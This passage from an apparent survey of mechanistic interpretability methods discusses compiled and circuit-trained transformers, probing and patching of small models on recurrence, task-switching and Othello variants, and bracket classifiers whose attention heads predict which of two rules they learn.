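The second check also reveals a weakness in the scores. A method that names a feature only if changing it alters the model's answer will leave out $x_{11}$ on half of all Syn4 inputs, even if the model follows the rule perfectly, because both branches give the same answer on those inputs. INVASE's leak produces the same 50% miss rate. The two can be told apart by where the misses occur. INVASE's are on one side of the switch, while the other method's are on both sides, wherever the branches agree.

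### Transformers compiled from programs

Even a model that passes every check might compute the rule in an unexpected way. The one-layer and two-layer models for the three-bit rule produce matching outputs on each of the eight inputs but use different mechanisms. The solvers of the 2023 hidden-function challenge had no known mechanism to compare their account with, so they faced the same uncertainty.

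Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by not training the model. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a program written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 so that its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. *Select* specifies which positions attend to which, *aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions, and operations on single positions become MLPs.

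If the sequence consists of *s*, *a*, *b* and a readout token at positions 1 to 4, a simplified program for the three-bit rule is:

```
switch  = aggregate(select(position == 1), token)
address = 2 if switch == 0 else 3
label   = aggregate(select(position == address), token)
```

For the input (0, 1, 0), the first line copies *s* = 0 to the readout position. The second line turns it into the address 2, and the third fetches the token at position 2, which is *a* = 1. The compiled model needs a head and an MLP in its first layer and a head in its second.

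Since the program fixes the mechanism, it provides correct answers for each kind of evidence:

| Test at the readout position | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Probe for *s* after the first head | perfect |
| Patch *switch* before the first MLP | the model fetches the other bit |
| Patch *switch* after the first MLP | no effect |
| Patch *address* after the first MLP | the model fetches the other bit |
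| Probe for *s* at the end | still perfect, if no later step erases it |

After the first MLP, the model still encodes *s* in the variable *switch* but uses only the address. A researcher who relied on the probe would conclude that the model uses *s* in later layers than it does, and patching would correct this error.

TPR and FDR can be computed for components as well as for input features. Three components matter here, so a method that identifies both heads but misses the MLP has a TPR of two thirds. One could also compile the one-layer solution, and a method meant to reveal mechanisms should give different results for the two models.

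Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and components that the program doesn't need do nothing. Compiled models have no spare copies of a feature, small useless contributions from other heads or features that share a direction. A method that examines one dimension at a time could therefore do very well on compiled models and fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues also used training to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, which makes variables share directions as they often do in trained networks.

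### Trained models with a prescribed circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) looked for a middle way in *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers that they trained to follow a known circuit. They assign each variable of a program to a component of an ordinary transformer, then train it on three goals at once:

1. The model should give the correct answers.
2. After a patch to an assigned component, the model should answer as the program would with the corresponding variable replaced.
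3. Patches to components outside the circuit should not change the answer.

For the three-bit rule, suppose the first head has to carry *s* to the readout position. Training would patch that head's output from an input with *s* = 1 into a run on (0, 1, 0), and push the model towards the answer 0. It would also patch a head with no assigned role and push the model to keep its original answer of 1.

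These weights come from gradient descent and look more like an ordinary model's than compiled weights do. The third goal is still artificial, since an ordinary model may divide the signal for *s* between two heads, which this training discourages. If a method can't find the circuit in one of these models, there is little reason to trust it on an ordinary one, but success is weaker evidence because ordinary circuits may be harder to find.

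Later benchmarks have extended both approaches. *TracrBench* (2024) collects 121 programs with their compiled transformers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a model from InterpBench but mainly uses language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For those, it scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. In *MIB*'s tests of finding a given variable inside a model, the best method learned directions from patching experiments. The features found by sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

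It is unclear how often ordinary training produces anything like a compiled program. A compiled transformer may be a reasonable stand-in for the models that the 2026 work on decompiling to RASP reduced to short programs. Most of those models also handled inputs longer than any in training. A classifier trained on sequences of one fixed length provides no similar evidence that it works like a program, and it may have memorised regions of the input space, as the model in the hidden-function challenge appears to have done.

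## Small transformers trained on sequences whose rule changes

Researchers don't know the mechanism of an ordinarily trained model in advance, as they do with a compiled model, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence to find it. The recurrence study by Chen and colleagues uses probes, attention maps and input changes to examine one family of small transformers, with both named and latent rules.

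### Named and latent recurrences

Each new number in a sequence is a weighted sum of the two before it:

$$q_t=a_1q_{t-1}+a_2q_{t-2}\pmod{127}$$

The pair $(a_1,a_2)$ is the rule. Rule (1, 1) adds the last two numbers, and rule (2, 3) adds twice the last number to three times the one before it. In the tagged version, the model predicts each number at the tag for its rule, so attention from that position can depend on the rule even in the first layer. In the latent version, the model has to compare at least three numbers to tell which rule is active.

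The baseline model, which learned ten tagged rules but only two latent ones, has two layers and 1,024 dimensions. The researchers trained it on all the rules at once. Four layers were enough for 20 tagged rules, and a deeper or wider model could learn three latent ones. With four latent rules, models with up to 12 layers or 4,096 dimensions fitted the training sequences but stayed near chance on new ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives four as the most that joint training achieved, so the exact limit is unclear.)

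Introducing the rules gradually helped more than enlarging the model. The researchers started with two latent rules and added another whenever test accuracy reached 95%. Two-layer models then learned five rules, and four-layer models learned ten.

The amount of data for each rule also mattered. In one case, a model learned a rule from 30% of its possible sequences, but failed when the training data also included 5% of the sequences for another rule. In another case, 30% was too little on its own but enough when the model also saw 50% of the other rule's sequences.

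A two-layer transformer can represent more latent rules than the baseline learned. Chen and colleagues prove this with a construction that works for any fixed pool of rules:

1. The first layer's heads fetch the preceding numbers. At each position, its MLP checks every rule in the pool against the latest step and marks the rules that this step violates.
2. The second layer's heads collect the marks from the last few positions. Its MLP then applies a rule with no violations to the latest numbers.

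Several rules may pass the checks. A sequence of zeros, for example, fits every rule. But once the model has seen four numbers, all the rules that pass predict the same next number, so the model does not need to identify the true one.

For ten rules, the formulas in the proof give 28 dimensions and at most 7,530 neurons per MLP, while the baseline has 1,024 dimensions and 8,192 neurons. The comparison is approximate because the construction omits the trained models' normalisation steps. Still, both this comparison and the success of step-by-step training suggest that the baseline failed on three latent rules because training did not find a solution.

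Other work also suggests that the limit of a few latent rules is specific to this set-up. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers learned sequences defined by $x_{t+1}=ax_t+c$ modulo *m* and could continue sequences with values of *a* and *c* not seen in training. When the modulus was fixed, this worked for values up to $2^{32}$. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), which covers harder generators, found that larger moduli required a curriculum from easier to harder cases.

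He and colleagues found that their models began to handle unseen functions as the number of training functions grew, but only with at least two layers. A pool of four rules may therefore be harder than a pool of hundreds, because a model can memorise sequences from a small pool but needs a general method for a large one. Nobody has tested this explanation on the recurrence task.

A hidden rule can also determine which earlier token matters. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the next token depends on the token a certain number of steps back, and that number varies between sequences. The trained transformers learned to infer the number from the context and copy the token at that distance. The paper also gives a three-layer construction that does this.

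### Where the latent rule becomes readable

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to tell rule (1, 1) from rule (2, 3) in six models. They probed the combined output of each layer's attention heads and the activations of its MLP neurons at every position. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the third to sixteenth numbers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Layer 1, heads | Layer 1, MLP | Layer 2, heads | Layer 2, MLP |
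|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, width 256, 2 heads | 0.492 | 0.480 | – | – |
| One layer, width 512, 4 heads | 0.487 | 0.487 | – | – |
| Two layers, width 256, 2 heads | 0.491 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.998 |
| Two layers, width 256, 4 heads | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Two layers, width 512, 2 heads | 0.491 | 0.489 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| Two layers, width 512, 4 heads | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

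Probes could not recover the rule from the first layer of any transformer, but they recovered it almost perfectly from the second layer's MLP in every one. The probes were scored partly on sequences that the transformers had trained on, and there was no untrained network as a control. But neither limitation easily explains such a large and consistent difference between layers.

The first layer may contain the numbers needed to identify the rule even though linear probes score near 0.5 there. The rule is a relation among three consecutive numbers, and any two of the three have the same joint distribution under both rules. If a vector holds the three numbers side by side, a linear probe can only add up a separate contribution from each, so it does no better than chance. Similarly, in the three-bit example, *s*, *a* and *b* determine the label, but no linear probe can compute it perfectly from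 them.

The two-layer model with width 256 and two heads fits this explanation. The output of its second-layer heads scored 0.502, but the next MLP scored 0.998. The MLP apparently made the rule linearly readable by combining information already present. In the other two-layer models, the heads' output also became more informative along the sequence. In one, the AUROC rose from 0.657 at the third number to 0.993 at the sixteenth.

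The one-layer models are harder to explain. They also learned the latent task, although they took much longer than the two-layer models. In a further test, the one-layer model with width 512 continued sequences correctly at least 99.5% of the time under either rule. Since the two rules usually give different next numbers, the model must respond to the difference between them. Yet probes for the rule performed at chance in both places tested.

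The model may encode the rule non-linearly, or in a place the researchers did not probe, such as the residual stream after the MLP. It may also predict the next number directly from the recent ones, without representing the rule separately. Chen and colleagues leave open how one-layer models handle several rules, but their results show that a rule can affect a model's predictions even if linear probes at two natural places don't find it.

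### Breaking the earlier sequence

The first two numbers and the rule determine each sequence, so even a very accurate model could in principle predict later numbers from the beginning of the sequence without using the recent ones.

For the latent version, the researchers drew the first six numbers at random, generated the next two by one of the rules, and asked the model for the ninth. The last four numbers were enough to identify the rule and apply it. The researchers used 200 random beginnings per rule and tested five models, one with a single layer and four with two. Accuracy was between 98% and 100%.

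They then kept everything else fixed and gave the fifth number each of its 127 possible values. This left only the last three numbers as reliable evidence of the rule. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 99.6%, with only one model below 95%. The last three numbers were therefore nearly sufficient, though earlier ones still had some influence.

The attention maps suggest a larger role for the earlier numbers than the input tests do. When predicting $q_t$, one head in a latent-rule model attended to $q_{t-4}$. For the ninth number, this is the fifth, which the researchers had varied with little effect. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on the input tests rather than the attention maps.

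The head's attention to $q_{t-4}$ may still have been useful. A model can use that number to check the rule a second time, by testing whether $q_{t-2}$ follows from $q_{t-3}$ and $q_{t-4}$. It could rely on this check and still answer correctly most of the time when the check fails, because the latest step also identifies the rule. The small drops in accuracy fit this reading, but ablating the head would be a better test.

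For the tagged version, the researchers could draw every number at random and keep only the tags, because the tag identifies the rule. They compared each prediction with the result of applying the tagged rule to the last two numbers. All four models trained on complete sequences matched this result every time. This is strong evidence that they use the tag and the last two numbers. A model that relied on earlier numbers would have failed, since they were unrelated to the last two.

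The researchers also trained four models with a mask token in place of some of the numbers, at a rate of 10% and never two in a row. They tested these models without masks:

| Model trained with masking | Both rules | Rule (1, 1) | Rule (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 29% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So half of the models failed, and only on rule (1, 1). Chen and colleagues suggest that the failing models also use numbers further back. That would make sense after training with masks, since a model must use earlier numbers whenever one of the last two is missing. But random sequences are also out-of-distribution, so some wrong answers may reflect a general disruption. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding a formula that the models do follow on the random inputs.

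### Recovering the formula from random inputs

Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding such formulas and applied it to models trained on a single rule. Under rule (1, 1), the numbers 5, 8 and 13 lead to 21. A model can get 21 as 8 + 13, but if the 13 is masked it can use the equivalent formula

$$q_t=2q_{t-2}+q_{t-3}$$

and get 21 as 2 × 8 + 5. Both formulas are correct on every valid sequence, so test accuracy can't distinguish them. On the invalid sequence 5, 8, 40, however, the first gives 48 and the second still gives 21.

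The method has four steps:

1. Collect the positions that receive substantial attention in any head or layer, and add the most recent ones. These are only candidates.
2. Fill the visible positions with independent random numbers, keep the masks where they are, and record the model's predictions.
3. Look for coefficients $\beta_d$, one for each candidate distance *d*, that reproduce the predictions:

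$$\hat q_{t+1}=\sum_d\beta_d\,q_{t-d}\pmod{127}$$

4. Measure how often the formula gives the same number as the model.

For the third step, the researchers first try to solve the equations exactly. If no exact solution exists, they use RANSAC, which fits formulas to small random samples and keeps the formula that matches the most predictions overall.

In three masked cases, the recovered formulas agreed with the model on 90.0% to 98.8% of random inputs, while random guesses would agree on less than 1%. All three formulas differed from the original rule. In one case, the last two numbers were masked and the model combined more distant ones. So the model used different features depending on which numbers were visible, although the underlying rule never changed.

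This is a good use of attention maps, because a mistake at the first step tends to show up later. If the model uses a position that is missing from the list of candidates, the number there varies at random and lowers the agreement. If the list contains a position the model ignores, its coefficient should come out as zero. But the method only looks for linear formulas, so it would miss non-linear ones. The remaining disagreement of up to 10% is also unexplained.

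The method also revealed shortcuts in models trained on rules with three terms. Take the rule $q_t=q_{t-1}+q_{t-2}+q_{t-3}$. Subtracting the same equation for $q_{t-1}$ gives

$$q_t=2q_{t-1}-q_{t-4}$$

This version needs two numbers instead of three, but it goes back one step further, so it can't predict the first new number. When a shortcut became available after one or three further steps, the models learned it easily and struggled with the original rule. With delays of five or seven steps, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With longer delays, they tended to learn the original rule directly.

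For one model with a short delay, the recovered formula matched the original rule at the earliest positions and the shortcut at later ones. An average over positions would hide this difference. Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in training led a similar model to follow the original rule at every position.

### Control tokens that stay in force

Gros (2025), in *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, reports much worse results for transformers on a task with named rules. The sequences consist of numbers modulo 16, and control tokens determine how they continue:

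- **Increment** adds 1 to the last number.
- **Addition** adds the last two numbers.
- **Reverse copy** repeats the earlier numbers in reverse order.
- **Context** raises the increment by 1 if the current task is increment. Otherwise it acts as another token for the current task.

Each control token applies until the next one, which appears at random three to nine steps later. Gros counts only predictions of numbers, not of control tokens.

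A standard transformer with 60 layers was right 45% of the time on the full task, compared with 6% for random guessing. An LSTM and a deep MLP, both with more parameters, did about as well. Gros also tried what he calls expressive attention, which replaces the softmax. If *z* is the product of a query and a key, the weights are proportional to

$$\frac{z^2}{1+z^2}$$

instead of to an exponential function of *z*. A position then gets little weight if its key is perpendicular to the query, whereas with softmax it gets the least if the two point in opposite directions.

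| Tasks in the mix | Softmax attention | Expressive attention |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 45% | 58% |
| Increment, addition, reverse copy | 48% | 70% |
| Increment, addition | 80% | 99% |
| Increment, reverse copy | 84% | 92% |

The only model that did well on the full task was a cisformer with expressive attention, which reached about 95%. A cisformer has separate weights for each position, whereas a standard transformer uses the same weights at every position. With softmax attention, the cisformer did no better than the LSTM and the MLP. The comparison with the standard transformer is not entirely even, because the cisformer had 1.3 million parameters and the standard transformer had 240,000.

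Gros concludes that standard transformers cannot solve the task. The tagged models of Chen and colleagues show that this conclusion can't extend to switching between named rules in general. The two studies differ in many ways:

| | Chen and colleagues, tagged version | Gros, standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A control token applies to | the next number | every number until the next control token |
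| Its place in the input | a separate token at the readout position | part of the vector for a number, often several steps back |
| Rules | weighted sums of the last two numbers | sums, copying from memory, changes to the current rule |
| Layers and width | 2 and 1,024 | 60 and 20 |
| Vectors for the numbers | learned | fixed, with one dimension per number |
| Learning rate | falls during training | constant |

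The mix of increment and addition most closely matches the recurrence task, since neither rule needs more than the last two numbers. The standard transformer still reached only 80%, so the memory demands of reverse copying cannot fully explain its low accuracy. One plausible cause is the width of 20, which leaves little room for intermediate results. Another is that the model has to find the latest control token among several, while a tagged recurrence model receives the right tag directly. Expressive attention raised the figure to 99% with the same number of layers, so how the model computes attention weights must also matter, at least at this width and with this training.

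Gros reports overall accuracies and does not probe the models or intervene on them, so we don't know whether the standard transformer failed to identify the current task or identified it and failed to carry it out. Accuracy by task and by distance from the last control token would give a first indication. If errors became more common further from the token, the model would probably be losing track of the switch. A more direct comparison would be to train the recurrence models with a tag only where the rule changes.

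### Games with conflicting rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied switching in a much richer task, the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on lists of moves and found that linear probes could recover the board. They also found that changing the encoded board changed the predicted moves. Chawla and colleagues trained models on a mix of games from two rule sets, with no token showing which one applied.

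One variant of Othello, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. Another, DelFlank, removes enclosed discs from the board and changes the starting position and legal moves. A third, Iago, is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares. The models have eight layers and 512 dimensions, so they are deeper but narrower than the recurrence baseline. Mixed models trained on 20 million games of each of two kinds and predicted the legal moves of both almost perfectly.

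The researchers trained separate probes for the two games on the same mixed model and compared the probes' directions for each square. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in early and late layers. For ordinary Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. This rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other, but such a rotation gives about 0.68 even for random directions.

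They also tested whether the model used these directions. They changed the encoded state of a square by adding a probe's direction to the activations in all eight layers, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. A probe from the other game worked nearly as well as the matching one, which suggests that the model represents the board in largely the same way for both games.

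However, this test is not very sensitive to small differences. If two directions have a similarity of 0.67, adding one also moves the activation two thirds as far along the other. A strong intervention in every layer might then succeed even if the model stored the two boards along somewhat different directions. The researchers note that intervening on all layers may be excessive.

The Iago results show that the model uses the same structure for ordinary Othello and Iago, although their tokens differ. The similarity between the two games' directions was 0.03, no higher than for random directions, but one rotation per layer raised it to 0.98. The researchers then fitted a single rotation to the activations of all layers together. Applying it at any of the first seven layers while the model processed an ordinary game made the model predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

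A shared board representation is not enough for games that conflict. Many opening sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the best prediction after such a sequence combines the legal moves of both games. The more often the two games gave a square different contents, the less similar the directions representing it in the two games were. This relation accounted for 35% of the variation between squares at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8.

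The researchers also trained probes to predict the probability that a sequence came from each game, and compared them with a probe on the raw moves. Probes on layers 1 to 4 were no better than this baseline, while those on layers 5 to 8 were about 90% accurate. As in the recurrence models, a latent rule became linearly readable only after earlier layers had processed the tokens.

The researchers looked for the responsible components by setting the output of one component at a time to zero and measuring the effect on the layer-5 signal for the correct game. Zeroing the layer-4 MLP had the largest effect, and this MLP's output distinguished the games almost only on squares where their boards differed. Zeroing one attention head in layer 5 reduced the signal by 1.77, while zeroing the next most important head reduced it by only 0.17. The researchers describe a path from the layer-4 MLP through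 this first head to the layer-5 MLP.

They then pushed these components towards one game or the other on sequences that were legal in both. They measured the share of probability on ordinary Othello's moves among the moves that only one game allows:

| Intervention | Ordinary Othello's share |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Push towards ordinary Othello | 68% |
| Push towards NoMidFlip | 1% |

The same kind of push on the second most important head had no effect. This is good evidence that the path influences which rules the model applies, though the influence was much stronger in one direction than the other.

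Ablating the path hardly changed overall performance. The total probability on legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, while the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. The overall figure understates the path's role because most predictions don't depend on which game is being played. But legal moves lost more probability than wrong-game moves gained, so the ablation probably also disrupted the model in other ways.

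The mechanism was different for ordinary Othello and DelFlank. Few DelFlank games stay legal in ordinary Othello for long: out of 20 million, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, probes at layer 5 recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%, so the model evidently represented these sequences as ordinary Othello games.

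Pushing the model towards DelFlank worked at layers 2 and 3 but had almost no effect at layer 5, where the push towards NoMidFlip had worked best. At layer 2, the push towards DelFlank also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77%. A researcher who tested only layer 5 would have concluded that the model couldn't switch to DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single architecture, so the exact layers and heads may differ in other runs.

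### Classification rules set by the prompt

In the recurrence and game tasks, the model chooses among a few fixed rules. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) studies classification with a new rule in every prompt. Three random directions are drawn for each prompt, one per class, and a point belongs to the class whose direction it matches best. The model is given 64 labelled points in seven dimensions and has to classify another. The rule is latent because the directions never appear in the prompt.

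The researchers used models with one, two or five layers, each with a single attention head and no MLP. The models were about as accurate as logistic regression, and accuracy improved with depth. To make the weights readable, the researchers trained a second version in which every layer randomly shuffled the coordinates of the points and the classes. These layers couldn't rely on any particular coordinate, and each of their combined weight matrices came close to a pattern with only two adjustable numbers.

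The resulting procedure is simple. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the current vectors for example *i* and its label, with the average over classes subtracted from $y_i$, and let *x* and *y* be those for the test point. Each layer computes

$$w_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i(\alpha\,x\cdot x_i+\gamma\,y\cdot y_i),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha'\sum_i w_ix_i,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\gamma'\sum_i w_iy_i$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ are learned numbers. The test point starts with *y* = 0, so it first attends to examples with similar features and picks up their labels. In later layers, it also attends to examples whose labels match the ones it has picked up. The examples update one another in the same way, which can pull each class together and push the classes apart.

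The shuffled model is a separate model, so it may work differently from the original. Lutz and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. After averaging over five training runs, the two models' probabilities for the correct class agreed closely ($R^2$ above 0.98), and the models responded similarly to small changes in the test point and the examples. The simplified procedure matched the original model's outputs less closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. It is a good approximation, but models with the same outputs can still work differently inside, as the two solutions to the three-bit rule show.

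Unlabelled examples should also help under this procedure, because they show where the classes cluster. Lutz and colleagues tested this by training models on prompts with only eight labelled points. Adding up to 120 unlabelled points raised accuracy from about 75% to over 80%, and the weights had the same pattern as before.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes one-layer models on a similar task as performing kernel gradient descent, which improves a classifier step by step using similarities between points. Lutz and colleagues consider gradient descent a misleading description of in-context classification, but the two accounts may be compatible for a single layer. Since *y* starts at zero, their procedure reduces to a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity to the test point. One step of kernel gradient descent gives the same kind of vote if the classifier starts with no preference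 between classes.

The accounts differ for deeper models, where the procedure of Lutz and colleagues also moves the points *x* and $x_i$, while ordinary gradient descent leaves them fixed. Blocking the updates to these points but keeping those to the labels would show how much the model's predictions depend on this movement.

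## Many models trained on data that fit two rules

With a switching rule, the training data determine which feature matters for each input. In the three-bit rule (the label is *a* if *s* = 0 and *b* if *s* = 1), a model that always answers *a* gets a quarter of the training inputs wrong, so training pushes it towards using the switch. But suppose a researcher removes every training input in which *a* and *b* differ. Copying *a*, copying *b* and following the switch then all give the right label on the four inputs that remain. The data no longer settle which rule the model should learn, but the four missing inputs reveal which one it did learn:

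| Test input (*s*, *a*, *b*) | Copying *a* | Copying *b* | Following the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two models that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different rules from data that fit both, so researchers need to train many models to see what is typical. They can then also test whether a model's internals, measured only on familiar inputs, predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

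### 270 bracket classifiers

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues applied this design to strings of brackets in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024). The full 2025 version of the study covers 270 transformers, each trained to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false.

Both of the competing rules depend on a string's depth. After *j* brackets, this is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

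$$d_j=o_j-c_j$$

The equal-count rule accepts a string if its depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero. For example, "(())" satisfies both rules. The string "())(" has depths 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it satisfies only the equal-count rule.

In training, strings labelled true satisfied both rules and strings labelled false satisfied neither. The new test strings all had equal counts but weren't nested. The researchers scored the models by the nesting rule, so a model that rejects every new string gets 100% and a model that follows the equal-count rule gets 0%. The training data support both rules equally, so a low score isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense.

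The models had one, two or three layers. The researchers set weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained 30 models for each combination of depth and weight decay, varying the number of heads, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

### Behaviour on new strings

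On the new strings, accuracy had one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. The number of layers made a large difference:

| Layers | Typical behaviour on new strings | Models that accept all of them | Models that reject at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal count, or a first-symbol heuristic | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| 2 | approximately nesting | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 |
| 3 | varied | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 |

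Only three models rejected every new string, so most of those that leaned towards nesting had learned it imperfectly.

The difference is probably because a one-layer model cannot compute the depth at each position before the readout position attends to it. Counting brackets requires only a sum over the string, which one layer can compute. With two layers, the first can compute depths and the second can detect negative ones. The three-layer results show that adding layers doesn't guarantee that a model learns the nesting rule.

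Twelve one-layer models scored about 55% on the new strings. They accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the new strings began with a closing one. Their answers on individual strings were almost identical, which would not happen if they were guessing, as the score alone might suggest.

On familiar data, this first-symbol heuristic would be right only about 75% of the time, because all true strings begin with an opening bracket, but so do half of the false ones. The 12 models were far more accurate than that, so another mechanism must determine their answers on familiar strings.

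All 12 had trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned the equal-count rule. Most one-layer models seem to pass through a first-symbol phase during training, and the researchers suggest that weight decay later removes what remains of it. Weight decay also made two-layer models more consistent, and at the highest setting all of them learned the nesting rule. The number of heads had no significant effect.

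Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could also change a model's accuracy on new strings by more than 90 percentage points without affecting its accuracy on familiar ones. Models that learned the equal-count rule often did so as soon as they had mastered the training task, while those that learned the nesting rule usually took much longer. Every LSTM trained on the same data scored above 60% on the new strings, so the transformers' tendency to learn the equal-count rule depends on their architecture as well as the data.

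### Attention heads that track depth

The researchers next examined how the heads attended from the readout position, an end-of-sequence token. They used strings in which the depth is negative at some positions and zero or positive at others. They call a head hierarchical if it consistently favours positions by the sign of their depth, on at least 80% of these strings. There are two main types:

- A negative-depth detector attends to positions with negative depth, which are the ones that prove a string isn't nested.
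- A sign-matching head attends to positions whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the last bracket, with zero counted as positive.

In "())(", a negative-depth detector attends to the third bracket, while a sign-matching head attends to the other three. In ")()", whose depths are −1, 0 and −1, both types attend to the first and third brackets.

Two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones. This also held within groups of models that had the same depth and weight decay. In every group with mixed results, the median accuracy of models without these heads was no higher than the bottom quartile of models with them.

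Models with a hierarchical head almost always followed the nesting rule, but some models without one did too, so the absence of such a head was less informative than its presence. This is unsurprising, because Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention can be enough for bracket tasks.

### What happens when attention is uniform

To test whether the models needed these attention patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and changed nothing else. Accuracy on new strings fell in models with a negative-depth detector, as expected if these heads help the model to nest, but rose in models with a sign-matching head. So although sign-matching heads indicated that a model would nest, the attention in these models made them nest less.

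The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The heads don't seem to be remnants of an earlier phase, since weight decay made them more common.

A sign-matching head could fail on the new strings because of how it is defined. Every new string has equal counts and therefore ends at depth zero, so the head always attends to positions with zero or positive depth and away from the violations. Familiar strings with negative depths have unequal counts and often end below zero, and when they do, the head attends to the violations.

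The two head types have opposite effects when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on new strings. But when they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they do for the predictions, uniform attention tends to lower accuracy on new strings for both types. The heads that someone could find without new data therefore seem mostly to support nesting.

The test also can't show which head was responsible, because the researchers changed all heads at once and sign-matching heads may often occur alongside other heads that matter more. They changed all heads to treat all models alike, since some have several hierarchical heads and others have none. When they changed one head at a time and looked at the one with the largest effect in each model, the pattern was the same but weaker. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern also gave the same result. These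 checks make the effect more credible, though selecting the head with the largest effect can exaggerate its size.

On familiar strings, uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so testing familiar strings alone would have shown little about how the models handle new ones.

The researchers suggest that backup components compensate on familiar data, but a simpler explanation is the design of the data. An ablation can't distinguish two rules on inputs where they give the same answer, and every familiar false string breaks both rules. A model that can no longer track depth can still reject these strings by counting, and uniform attention is enough for counting.

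### Prediction as a test of an interpretation

Wen and colleagues asked whether a model with a readable attention pattern necessarily implements the solution that the pattern suggests, and whether readable heads matter more for the task than other heads. The bracket classifiers suggest that the answer to both questions can be no, although the pattern may still provide some information about the model.

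The bracket study therefore proposes judging an interpretation by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs. It compares this to twin studies in genetics, which provide information about heredity without changing any genes. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, and ablating a head can do the same in a transformer. The study also argues that an algorithm can leave traces in a model's activations that help to identify the algorithm, even if the model doesn't use those traces.

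One objection is that a correlation found in one set of models may not hold for a new kind of model. The study includes a partial test of this. The researchers tried to predict which models would nest, using three kinds of information:

| Basis for the prediction | Randomly chosen unseen models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
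| Five attention statistics on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The training settings alone gave the best predictions for models similar to those already studied, but they were almost useless for new combinations of settings, where attention patterns still helped.

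The objection still partly holds, because the predictions based on heads became clearly less accurate. The unseen models also had the same task and basic architecture, with one to three layers. A model with ten layers or a different training objective would be a harder test.

The researchers found a similar correlation in 79 six-layer language models that turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ for sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main one is "does". Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would move it in new ones, with an AUROC of 0.76.

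These heads were informative but had no measurable effect, since ablating them changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Nothing indicated that they worked against the rule they predicted. The researchers treat the sign-matching heads as proof that this can happen, not as evidence that it is common.

Causal evidence may still give better predictions where it is available. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. Features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this most reliably on out-of-distribution data. This is compatible with the bracket results, because the bracket study predicted which rule each of many models would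 follow, not whether outputs would be correct. But it is a reason to keep using causal tests even when a correlation predicts well.

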